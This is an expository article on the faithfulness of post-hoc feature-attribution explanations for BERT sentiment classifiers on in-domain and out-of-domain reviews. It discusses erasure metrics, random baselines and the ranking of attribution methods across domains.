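# Post-hoc explanations on in-domain and out-of-domain data, and how to choose an explanation method

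## What a post-hoc explanation claims and how its faithfulness is scored

A post-hoc explanation describes why a machine-learning model made a prediction. A separate method produces the explanation after training, without changing the model. One of the most common kinds is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) an importance score. The highest-scoring parts make up the rationale, which users typically see as highlighted words when the input is text. Researchers have mostly tested these methods in-domain, on data from the same source as the training data, but people also use models out-of-domain, on data from another source or a later period, without retraining them.

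*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compares explanations from three sentiment classifiers for the same Yelp restaurant review: "The kouign-amann is so amazing must taste to appreciate". All three classifiers were built on BERT-base, a language model that is small by today's standards, but one was trained on restaurant reviews and two on film reviews. The same attribution method highlighted "must taste" for the restaurant classifier and "amazing" for both film classifiers. Someone who has only a film classifier to sort restaurant reviews would see "amazing" highlighted and have to decide whether to trust that explanation.

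### Faithfulness and plausibility

Trusting the highlight could mean agreeing that "amazing" is a good reason to call the review positive, or believing that the model relied on the word. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing these properties is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge confidently acts on a false account of the model, which may be worse than having no account.

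Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to follow the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reflect nothing the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of the measurement entirely, because people who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation. They would also exclude correct answers supplied by people, because an explanation method has to work when the model is wrong as well as when it is right. This matters more on out-of-domain data, where models usually make more mistakes.

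Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular region of the input space. Film reviews and restaurant reviews are plausibly two such regions, and a method may be faithful enough in one but not in the other.

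### How attribution methods compute importance

Chrysostomou and Aletras compared five attribution methods: attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. They did not include LIME and SHAP, which also appear throughout the literature.

Models such as BERT compute attention weights, which set how much each token (a word or a piece of one) contributes as the model builds its representation of the text. The attention method uses the normalised weights as importance scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest in *ERASER* that this often fails because each token's representation already contains information from its neighbours by the time the model applies the weights, so a large weight on "amazing" may have little to do with that word.

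Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output for the predicted class changes as that weight changes. A token with a large weight therefore gets a low score if changing the weight would barely change that output.

Input times gradient multiplies the numbers that encode each token by the gradient of the output with respect to those numbers. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is wrong where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x a score of zero even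 though the output depends only on x.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this. The method starts from a reference input x′, which for text is usually a vector of zeros, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

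The feature scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the reference. In the example above, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, equal to the full difference in output.

DeepLift (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) also needs a reference input. It compares every neuron's activation with its activation on the reference, then passes the differences back through the network under rules that make the contributions sum to the total change in output. This takes only one backward pass, and x again gets full credit in the example. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs on every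 input can receive different DeepLift scores, because the scores can depend on how a network is built.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a text with random words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's highlights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The explanation is implausible, and its implausibility was useful as a warning that the classifier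 would not carry over to other text.

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the words of a review arrive one at a time in random order, and we note how much the model's expected output changes when word i arrives. The SHAP value of word i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as a sum over every subset S of the other features, where F is the full set of features and f(S) is the expected output when the model knows only the features in S:

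$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Even a ten-word sentence has 1,024 subsets of words, so in practice people estimate the sum. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates it by running LIME's regression with weights that yield Shapley values, instead of the weights LIME's designers chose by rule of thumb.

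These methods can give different answers without anyone having made an error. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley calculation gives each variable 1/2, because in either order the output stays at 0 until the second variable arrives. They concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such differences to five choices that users rarely see:

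- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference to compare with
- which path to follow from the reference to the input
- which perturbed copies count as the neighbourhood of the input
- what quantity to pass back through the network

A highlight therefore depends on the method's assumptions as well as on the model.

Select-then-predict models avoid part of this problem by first selecting a piece of the input, called the rationale, and then predicting from that piece alone.

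### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers can't observe a trained network's reasoning directly, so they score faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The most common proxies for text use erasure, which means removing some words and checking how the prediction changes.

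DeYoung and colleagues proposed two erasure scores as part of ERASER, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence. Sufficiency measures how well the model keeps its prediction when given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls without the rationale. Sufficiency was originally a loss of probability, so lower was better. The later form reverses it and puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

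Write p(ŷ|x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class ŷ on the full text x. Let R be the rationale, x∖R the text without it, and 0 an empty input. The definitions that Chrysostomou and Aletras use are:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y|x) - p(\hat y|R)\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{Suff}(R) - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}$$

$$\mathrm{Comp}(R) = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y|x) - p(\hat y|x \setminus R)\bigr)$$

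$$\mathrm{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\mathrm{Comp}(R)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}$$

The denominator of both normalised scores is the drop in the model's probability between the full text and no text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) introduced this normalisation in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They call the drop the null difference and clip the normalised scores to lie between 0 and 1.

Carton and colleagues normalised the scores because raw scores depend heavily on the model. Their classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" even for an empty input. On a harmless comment, a rationale containing no words therefore got a nearly perfect raw sufficiency score of 0.971, although it explained nothing. They also compared models on the same rationales, made up of words that people had marked, so that any difference in score came from the model. In five of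 six datasets, those words had lower raw sufficiency for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT and their most accurate model overall, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler.

A worked example makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose that a film classifier reads "The soup was cold and the waiter was really rude", which has ten tokens, and gives the class "negative" a probability of 0.90. On an empty input it gives 0.50. An attribution method ranks "rude" first and "cold" second. From those two words alone the model gives 0.84, and from the other eight it gives 0.62. (All these probabilities are invented.)

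Raw sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.84) = 0.94. For the empty input it is 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is therefore (0.94 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28 before normalisation and 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70 after it. If the model had given 0.80 to "negative" on an empty input, raw sufficiency would still be 0.94, but the normalised score would fall to 0.40, because the model would have had most of its confidence without any input text.

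Two words are an arbitrary length for a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over several lengths (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens), and Chrysostomou and Aletras do the same with 2, 10, 20 and 50%. If we count a fraction of a token as one whole token, and assume that the method ranks "really", "waiter" and "soup" next, the example comes out like this:

| Rationale | "Negative" from the rationale alone | "Negative" without the rationale | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
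|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (1 token) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10% (1 token) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% (2 tokens) | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 50% (5 tokens) | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.70 | 0.55 |

An average score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Keeping half the words of a short review will preserve much of the prediction whichever words are kept, so even an uninformative ranking scores above zero. The usual baseline is the score obtained when importance values are assigned at random, and a method is useful only to the extent that it exceeds this score.

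With such a measure, faithfulness can be compared with plausibility. To score plausibility on the film reviews in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared each method's scores with the words that people had marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Attention reached 0.417 and LIME 0.280, hardly better than the 0.259 of random scores. They also measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when a method's top words are removed. The average drop was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. The choice between attention and LIME on these reviews therefore depends on which of the two criteria is used. The criteria agreed on two other datasets in the benchmark, one of fact-checking claims and one of logical inference between sentences, where LIME scored better than attention on both.

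The scores themselves can mislead, for example when an input contains redundant evidence or when its words interact. Another Wikipedia comment that Carton and colleagues examined contained two insults, only one of which the annotator had marked. The marked insult alone was enough for the prediction, so sufficiency was 1.0, but the other insult still supported the prediction when the marked one was removed, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is often untrue of language. Deleting "not" from "not bad", for instance, changes the meaning of the remaining word.

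A high score can also be manufactured, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows on ERASER. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, importance values assigned at random had a comprehensiveness of 0.05. Adding an algorithm for gaming the score raised it to 0.65, while the model's F1, a measure of predictive accuracy, stayed at 58.2. So a high score is never proof of faithfulness, though it is some evidence when nobody has tried to produce it.

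### Shifts in the data and shifts from perturbation

When a classifier trained on film reviews is applied to restaurant reviews, the new data can differ from the training data in two ways, which often occur together. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs. Restaurant reviews are full of words like "soup" and "waiter" that are rare in film reviews, so the model has had little training on them. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to the correct output. "Predictable" is a complaint about a thriller but may be praise for a lunch counter, in which case what the model learned about the word is wrong.

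Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for inputs that have been altered, whatever domain the data come from. An erasure test feeds the model texts such as "cold rude" or "The soup was and the waiter was really", which few people would write in any domain. The resulting change of distribution is a perturbation-induced shift. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the problem for images in 2017, noting that altering the important pixels may lower the score simply because the network has never seen such a picture. They had the same concern about Shapley calculations, which evaluate the model on mixtures of the input and the reference. It also applies to LIME, which runs the model on copies of the text with missing words. Perturbed inputs can therefore distort both an explanation and its faithfulness score.

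The two kinds of shift can occur separately. Giving a film classifier an intact restaurant review introduces only a shift in the data, while giving it a film review with half the words removed introduces only a perturbation-induced shift. But a sufficiency or comprehensiveness score on a restaurant review combines both shifts, because computing it requires giving the film classifier text from an unfamiliar domain with words removed. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no empirical test they could think of could separate the effects of perturbing the data from those of a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. A model is more likely to misbehave out-of-domain, which makes the score even harder to interpret.

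### Four meanings of "different results"

A claim that explanations "give different results" out-of-domain can refer to at least four things, and they call for different responses.

A method's score may change between domains. For example, if method A's sufficiency falls from 0.70 on film reviews to 0.60 on restaurant reviews, and method B's falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the film scores overstate the restaurant scores by 0.10, but A remains the better choice. Scores can also rise out-of-domain, as Chrysostomou and Aletras found in many cases, contrary to their expectation.

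If B had instead earned 0.65 on restaurant reviews, the ranking of the methods would have changed. This is more serious for someone choosing a method, because in-domain testing would have led them to the wrong one. Scores can change a lot without affecting the ranking, and a small change can reverse it when the scores are close, so evidence about score changes does not settle whether the ranking holds.

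Two methods may also disagree more with each other about the same prediction when the text is out-of-domain. For the same model and review, A highlights "cold" and B highlights "waiter". The min(x₁, x₂) example suggests that methods will sometimes disagree in-domain too, so the question is whether they disagree more out-of-domain. Average scores may not show this at all, since two methods can have the same average sufficiency over thousands of reviews while picking different words in most of them.

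Finally, explanations of models trained on different domains may highlight different words in the same text, as in the kouign-amann example. In this comparison the text and the attribution method stay fixed and the model changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras made the comparison on a larger scale by correlating the importance rankings that one method produced for an in-domain model and for a model trained on another domain. Two models with different training may well rely on different words, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. The highlighting of "must taste" for the restaurant classifier is therefore not evidence that "amazing" misdescribes the film classifiers. Checking that requires testing the film classifiers themselves on restaurant reviews.

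## Comparing methods on reviews from the training domain and from other domains

In 2022, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained sentiment classifiers on one kind of review, applied them to other kinds without retraining, and scored the explanations on both. They knew of no earlier work that measured the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations out-of-domain. The experiment is old and its models are small, but it appears to be the most direct evidence on the question.

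### Six datasets and twelve transfers

The six datasets form two groups of three. The first group is SST (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full-length film reviews) and Yelp, all labelled positive or negative. The second is Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods, labelled negative, neutral or positive. Chrysostomou and Aletras chose the groups so that two datasets in each would be close in subject and the third would be less similar.

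The datasets also differ in text length, size and class balance, so a change of domain is only one possible cause when a score changes between two test sets. SST sentences average 17 tokens and IMDB reviews about 240, so moving from SST to IMDB makes the text about fourteen times as long without changing the subject. The Yelp training set has 476,000 reviews, while SST has 6,920 training sentences. In the digital music data, about 94% of the training reviews are positive.

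Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT-base on each training set with five random seeds. They tested every model on its own test set and on the other two in its group, which makes six in-domain tests and twelve out-of-domain pairs. In each test, they ranked the tokens with their five attribution methods and with random importance values, and computed normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, averaged over the four rationale lengths.

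As one would expect, the models' F1 fell out-of-domain in all twelve pairs, by between 0.1 points (IMDB to Yelp) and 10.7 points (pantry to digital music). Chrysostomou and Aletras expected faithfulness to fall too.

### The scores rose, and so did the random scores

Five methods and twelve pairs give 60 out-of-domain results for each score. With the same model and method, comprehensiveness was higher out-of-domain than in-domain in 41 of the 60 results, and sufficiency was higher in 21. So the surprising finding that explanations often look more faithful out-of-domain comes mainly from comprehensiveness.

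The random baseline's scores changed in much the same way. Its comprehensiveness rose in ten of the twelve pairs and its sufficiency in four. Random importance values contain no information about the model, so they can't have become more faithful. Something else must have raised their scores, and it could have raised the real methods' scores too.

For the model trained on Yelp, Integrated Gradients had a sufficiency of 0.25 on Yelp and 0.41 on SST. The random baseline also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41, so on SST the words that Integrated Gradients picked preserved the prediction no better than randomly chosen words.

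Subtracting the random score from each result changes the overall pattern. With scores rounded to two decimals, the comprehensiveness margin over random was larger out-of-domain than in-domain in 21 of the 60 cases, smaller in 31 and the same in 8. Counting both scores, methods also failed to beat random more often out-of-domain, in 18 of 120 results (15%) compared with 6 of 60 in-domain (10%). The out-of-domain failures included attention and DeepLift on pantry reviews when the model was trained on instrument reviews.

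Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading. They recommend considering an attribution method for out-of-domain data only if it scores above the random baseline, and they suggest that a larger deviation from the baseline means a more faithful explanation. The minimum requirement is easy to defend, but whether a larger deviation is better depends on how one measures it.

### Ratio or difference

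The Yelp-trained model shows the problem. These are its comprehensiveness scores with DeepLift:

| Test reviews | F1 | Random | DeepLift | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (in-domain) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

DeepLift's scores were higher on film reviews, even though the model's F1 had dropped by eight to ten points. Whether its explanations became more faithful depends on how the scores are compared with random. By ratio, DeepLift went from 33% better than random to 21% better, so the explanations lost some of their value. The difference between the DeepLift and random scores suggests that nothing changed. Dividing that difference by the room left above the random score, since the scale stops at 1, gives 0.045, 0.048 and 0.049, a very slight improvement.

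Chrysostomou and Aletras write only of "deviation" and don't specify a ratio or a difference. Their advice rules out relying on the raw score, but neither it nor the published figures can show whether DeepLift got slightly worse or stayed the same. Because of rounding, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.24 to 1.43 on Yelp and from 1.17 to 1.30 on SST, so the apparent fall may not be real. Chrysostomou and Aletras report standard deviations for the models' accuracy but not for the faithfulness scores.

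DeepLift's margin over random on sufficiency was 0.06 on Yelp, 0.03 on SST and 0.07 on IMDB. By this measure, DeepLift was less useful on SST than on Yelp and about as useful on IMDB, however the comparison is calculated.

Whether we divide by the random score or subtract it doesn't affect the ranking of methods on one set of reviews, because the random score is the same for all of them. The choice matters for claims that compare test sets, such as "explanations lose a tenth of their value out-of-domain". Subtracting seems the safer default for these, because ratios become erratic when the random score is close to zero. When the rationale is only 2% of a Yelp review, for example, scaled attention has a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and random values 0.02. The ratio is 3, although the model's confidence hardly changes in either case.

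A better comparison would also account for how much random scores vary. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare each rationale with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the rationale beats, and the rationale's distance from the random average in standard deviations. In their illustration, "gorgeous" and "seductive" preserve a positive film review's classification better than 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. These measures would help show whether DeepLift's average margin of 0.04 comes from a small advantage on most reviews or a large advantage on a few, which would matter to a user.

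### Scaled attention came first in every test

Scaled attention was the exception to the mixed results. Averaged over rationale lengths, it beat the random baseline and the other four methods on both scores in all eighteen tests. Out of domain, it beat random by 0.07 to 0.31 on comprehensiveness and by 0.04 to 0.25 on sufficiency. In-domain testing would therefore have identified the best of the five methods for every new domain in the experiment.

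The ranking below first place was less stable across domains. For the SST-trained model, plain attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the five methods in-domain (0.22, against 0.26 for Integrated Gradients). On IMDB it was second with 0.34, while Integrated Gradients had 0.28. A user who could not compute scaled attention and chose a substitute from the in-domain ranking would have missed plain attention, the best remaining method on IMDB.

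The ranking of methods seems to depend more on the test reviews than on the training domain. Whichever of the three datasets the model was trained on, plain attention came last on SST and second on IMDB. On Yelp it came second for the two models trained on film reviews and last for the model trained on Yelp. SST has by far the shortest texts, so length may be part of the reason, although some of these gaps are only 0.01 and could easily be noise. If length is responsible, a ranking from short in-domain texts is a poor guide to the ranking on long out-of-domain texts, even when the subject is the same.

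Scaled attention's consistent lead is good evidence that the words it ranks highest affect these models' predictions more than the words the other methods rank highest, and the random baseline rules out the possibility that erasing any words would have the same effect. That is a substantial part of what people want from a faithful explanation. But all of this evidence comes from erasing tokens. If erasure favours words whose absence confuses BERT over words that BERT relied on when it read the full review, a method that is good at finding such words will win in every domain. A few wins on a different kind of test would do much more to rule this out than eighteen wins on the same kind.

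Scaled attention's lead also depends on averaging over rationale lengths. For the Yelp-trained model on SST, at the 2% length (at most one token in a typical SST sentence), it had a comprehensiveness of 0.09, while input times gradient and Integrated Gradients both had 0.12. Scaled attention's sufficiency of 0.46 was just below the random baseline's 0.47. Its advantage is therefore least certain in an interface that highlights one word per sentence.

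The comparison was also limited because it left out LIME and SHAP. Basu and Chakraborty include LIME in a smaller check on BERT-base, alongside Integrated Gradients, plain attention and a plain gradient method. LIME had the best sufficiency on SST-2, a version of SST, at 0.617. On IMDB it scored only 0.182, far behind the gradient method's 0.519. They did not test scaled attention, so their results don't show how LIME would compare with it. The results suggest that the ranking of methods can change between short and long film reviews, even with the same type of model.

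### The same reviews explained for two models

Chrysostomou and Aletras also kept the reviews the same and changed the model, comparing a method's importance rankings for an in-domain model with its rankings for a model from another domain. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient produced strong correlations for every pair of domains, while DeepLift produced little or none. Plain attention was in between, and its correlations were higher for closer domains (0.68 for SST and IMDB, 0.58 for SST and Yelp). Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that it might serve as a rough indicator of how far apart two domains are. They describe the correlations for scaled attention as low in their main results, but in an appendix they report a range from low to strong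 that they could not interpret.

The share of highlighted tokens that two models have in common gives a more concrete picture. With rationales of 10%, four of the twelve comparisons came out like this:

| Reviews | Models compared | Random | DeepLift | Scaled attention | Attention | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST and IMDB | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
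| Yelp | Yelp and SST | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pantry | Pantry and instruments | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Instruments | Instruments and digital music | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Chrysostomou and Aletras interpret this pattern in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They expected methods with high agreement to also pick words that work well in a select-then-predict model, but found the opposite. In their main results, they therefore conclude that low agreement indicates less attachment to spurious patterns learned in training. In the appendix, however, they take the high agreement of Integrated Gradients and input times gradient as a sign that those rankings generalise across domains, and attribute the methods' poor performance to weaknesses already present in-domain.

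The correlations alone don't support either conclusion. A method may rank words similarly for two models because both rely on the same words, or because the method is insensitive to the differences between them. All of these models started from the same pretrained BERT and were given the same reviews. If a method's ranking depended mostly on what the models share, it would show high agreement but reveal little about either model. The weak erasure scores of the two high-agreement methods make this plausible, since on SST neither had better sufficiency than random words for the Yelp-trained model.

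Low agreement could also come from random variation in training. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) trained the same classifier on the same data from four random starting points and compared the top quarter of tokens under scaled attention. For ordinary BERT models, the Jaccard similarity (the tokens in both sets divided by the tokens in either) was between 0.33 and 0.44, which means roughly 50 to 60% of the highlighted tokens were the same. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiment, models from different domains shared 27 to 54% of their top fifth. The comparison is rough because the data and rationale lengths differ, but much of the disagreement between domains might also appear between two models from the same domain. Measuring the effect of the domain would require subtracting this same-domain disagreement first.

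Chrysostomou and Aletras also print four reviews, including the kouign-amann review, with the words that scaled attention highlighted for each model. In the instrument review "Work great and sound good", both music-related models put most weight on "sound good" and the pantry model on "Work great". In a pantry review that began with "Delicious", the pantry model focused on that word, while the two music-related models focused on general terms such as "good" and "would recommend". In the film-review sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", both film models focused on "funny" and the Yelp model on "behavior".

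They conclude that a model's rationales consist mostly of terms from its training domain, and assume that models fail to generalise because they rely on features of the training data. The examples fit this conclusion and help show what a change of training domain can look like to a user. But there are only four, with no count of how often the pattern occurs. The examples also don't show whether the Yelp model relied on "behavior". Deleting the word and checking whether that model's prediction changed would be a first test.

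### Models trained to be more robust

Li and colleagues repeated the twelve transfers with models they had trained differently. They reported that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were higher in-domain than out-of-domain, except for the Yelp dataset. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result.

Li and colleagues' training method, REGEX, makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. It also masks the tokens with the lowest Integrated Gradients scores during training, and pushes the model's attention weights towards those scores. The result therefore concerns specially trained models. Li and colleagues also print scores for an ordinary BERT model, but these match Chrysostomou and Aletras's to the second decimal. They appear to be carried over from that earlier work, so they don't count as an independent replication.

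The detailed scores also match the summary only in part. For the SST-trained REGEX model, comprehensiveness rose out-of-domain, on both IMDB and Yelp, with all five methods. With scaled attention, it rose from 0.56 on SST to 0.75 on IMDB and 0.70 on Yelp. The random baseline was 0.22 on SST and no higher on the other two datasets, so it doesn't account for the rise. The same model's sufficiency fell on both datasets with every method. The instrument-trained model's comprehensiveness scores fit the summary better, since they fell with every method on both other kinds of Amazon review. The two studies' results differ less than their summaries suggest, because in both studies the direction of change depends on the score and on the pair of domains.

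Training with REGEX raised DeepLift's comprehensiveness on in-domain Yelp reviews from 0.16 to 0.63, almost level with scaled attention at 0.64. For ordinary BERT, no change of domain affected DeepLift's score nearly as much. A ranking of methods measured on one model may therefore not hold for another model with the same architecture and data but different training.

Some of the gain may come from REGEX models being trained on many texts with masked words, which makes the inputs of an erasure test more familiar. For the instrument-trained model in-domain, even the random baseline's sufficiency rose from 0.16 to 0.52. Scaled attention rose from 0.34 to 0.82, so its margin over random grew by less than its raw score, from 0.18 to 0.30.

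### Evidence from larger and newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated the experiment on large language models, although a less visible replication may exist. Several recent studies are similar.

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compared four BERT-type models on IMDB reviews and on Twitter posts that people had labelled for hate speech. SHAP scored higher than attention on both, and the two methods agreed less across domains. But sentiment and hate speech are different tasks with different labels, so a change in the explanations could come from the task as easily as from the language. Chrysostomou and Aletras avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed within each group.

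*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests a transfer from Yelp to SST-2. It trains a second network to predict Shapley values for a Yelp classifier, which is much faster than computing them. On SST-2, the predicted values had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with a compute-intensive estimate of the real ones, slightly better than the 0.46 of a Kernel SHAP estimate that took more than 90 times as long as the prediction. Predicted Shapley values can therefore be about as accurate on a new domain as a direct estimate made with limited compute. This does not show whether the Shapley values themselves remain faithful to the classifier, and the paper advises against explaining out-of-domain predictions without verification.

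*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests language models on new domains, including financial filings, but it examines learned dictionaries of internal features rather than word attributions.

The closest evidence on large language models comes from Basu and Chakraborty's study of seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested attention and gradient attributions for each model on four English datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB, for a total of 56 combinations. When they kept only the tokens an explanation selected and deleted the rest, the explanation scored worse than a typical random set of tokens in 18 of the 56. Fourteen of the 18 were gradient attributions, which often gave the most importance to function words at the start of a sentence. In those cases, the highlighted words direct the user away from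 the words that matter.

Basu and Chakraborty's study also supports using random baselines to evaluate written-out reasoning. They scored individual reasoning steps from ten large commercial and open models in 120 settings, once with raw ERASER-style scores and once against random baselines. The verdicts on comprehensiveness differed in 44% of the settings. In 92% of those disagreements, the raw score was favourable and the comparison with random baselines was not. The output got worse whichever steps they removed, so a high raw score was easy to get.

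These results also support using a random baseline with models far larger than BERT-base. They don't show how attribution rankings change out-of-domain, because Basu and Chakraborty did not compare in-domain with out-of-domain data. That comparison is also harder to set up for a general-purpose language model, whose training data may include restaurant, film and pantry reviews. Researchers could repeat the 2022 experiment by fine-tuning such a model on one kind of review and testing it on another, but they would first have to decide what counts as out-of-domain for a model that was probably already trained on both.

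## Why faithfulness scores can rise when the model does worse

In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiment, random importance values usually scored higher on comprehensiveness out-of-domain than in-domain, even though every model's F1 fell. This can happen because neither faithfulness score uses the correct label, and deleting words can change a wrong prediction as much as a right one.

F1 and the faithfulness scores also weight the reviews differently. F1 here is averaged over classes, so the rare negative and neutral classes count as much as the common positive class. The faithfulness scores are averaged over reviews, so every review counts equally. On digital music, where almost all the reviews are positive, the pantry model's F1 fell sharply, while the random comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.19.

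### What lower confidence does to the scores

Suppose that deleting words never raises the probability of the predicted class, and that the full text gives a higher probability than an empty input. The definitions then reduce to:

$$\mathrm{NormComp}(R) = \frac{p(\hat y|x) - p(\hat y|x \setminus R)}{p(\hat y|x) - p(\hat y|0)} \qquad \mathrm{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{p(\hat y|R) - p(\hat y|0)}{p(\hat y|x) - p(\hat y|0)}$$

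Suppose a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.50 on an empty input, and removing the rationale from the full text lowers that probability by 0.10. If the probability on the full text was 0.98, comprehensiveness is 0.10 / (0.98 − 0.50) = 0.21. If it was 0.80, comprehensiveness is 0.10 / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.33. Removing the rationale had the same effect in both cases, so the score is higher in the second only because the classifier was less confident.

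Sufficiency changes in the opposite direction. If the predicted probability is 0.10 lower with the rationale alone than with the full text, sufficiency is 0.79 for the confident classifier and 0.67 for the less confident one.

This example holds the fall at 0.10, but in practice the fall would probably change too. Temperature scaling gives a more realistic case. It divides a model's raw outputs by a number T before turning them into probabilities, and a larger T makes the model less confident. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) points out that the predicted class stays the same for every positive T. The table shows what happens if we raise T until 0.98 becomes 0.80, keeping the same rationale and the same random words:

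| Full text | Without the rationale | Without random words | Comprehensiveness of the rationale | Comprehensiveness of random words | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 2.2 |

Comprehensiveness doubles, although the classifier makes the same decisions based on the same evidence. Probabilities close to 1 are compressed, so removing the same evidence lowers a probability of 0.98 by less than it lowers one of 0.80.

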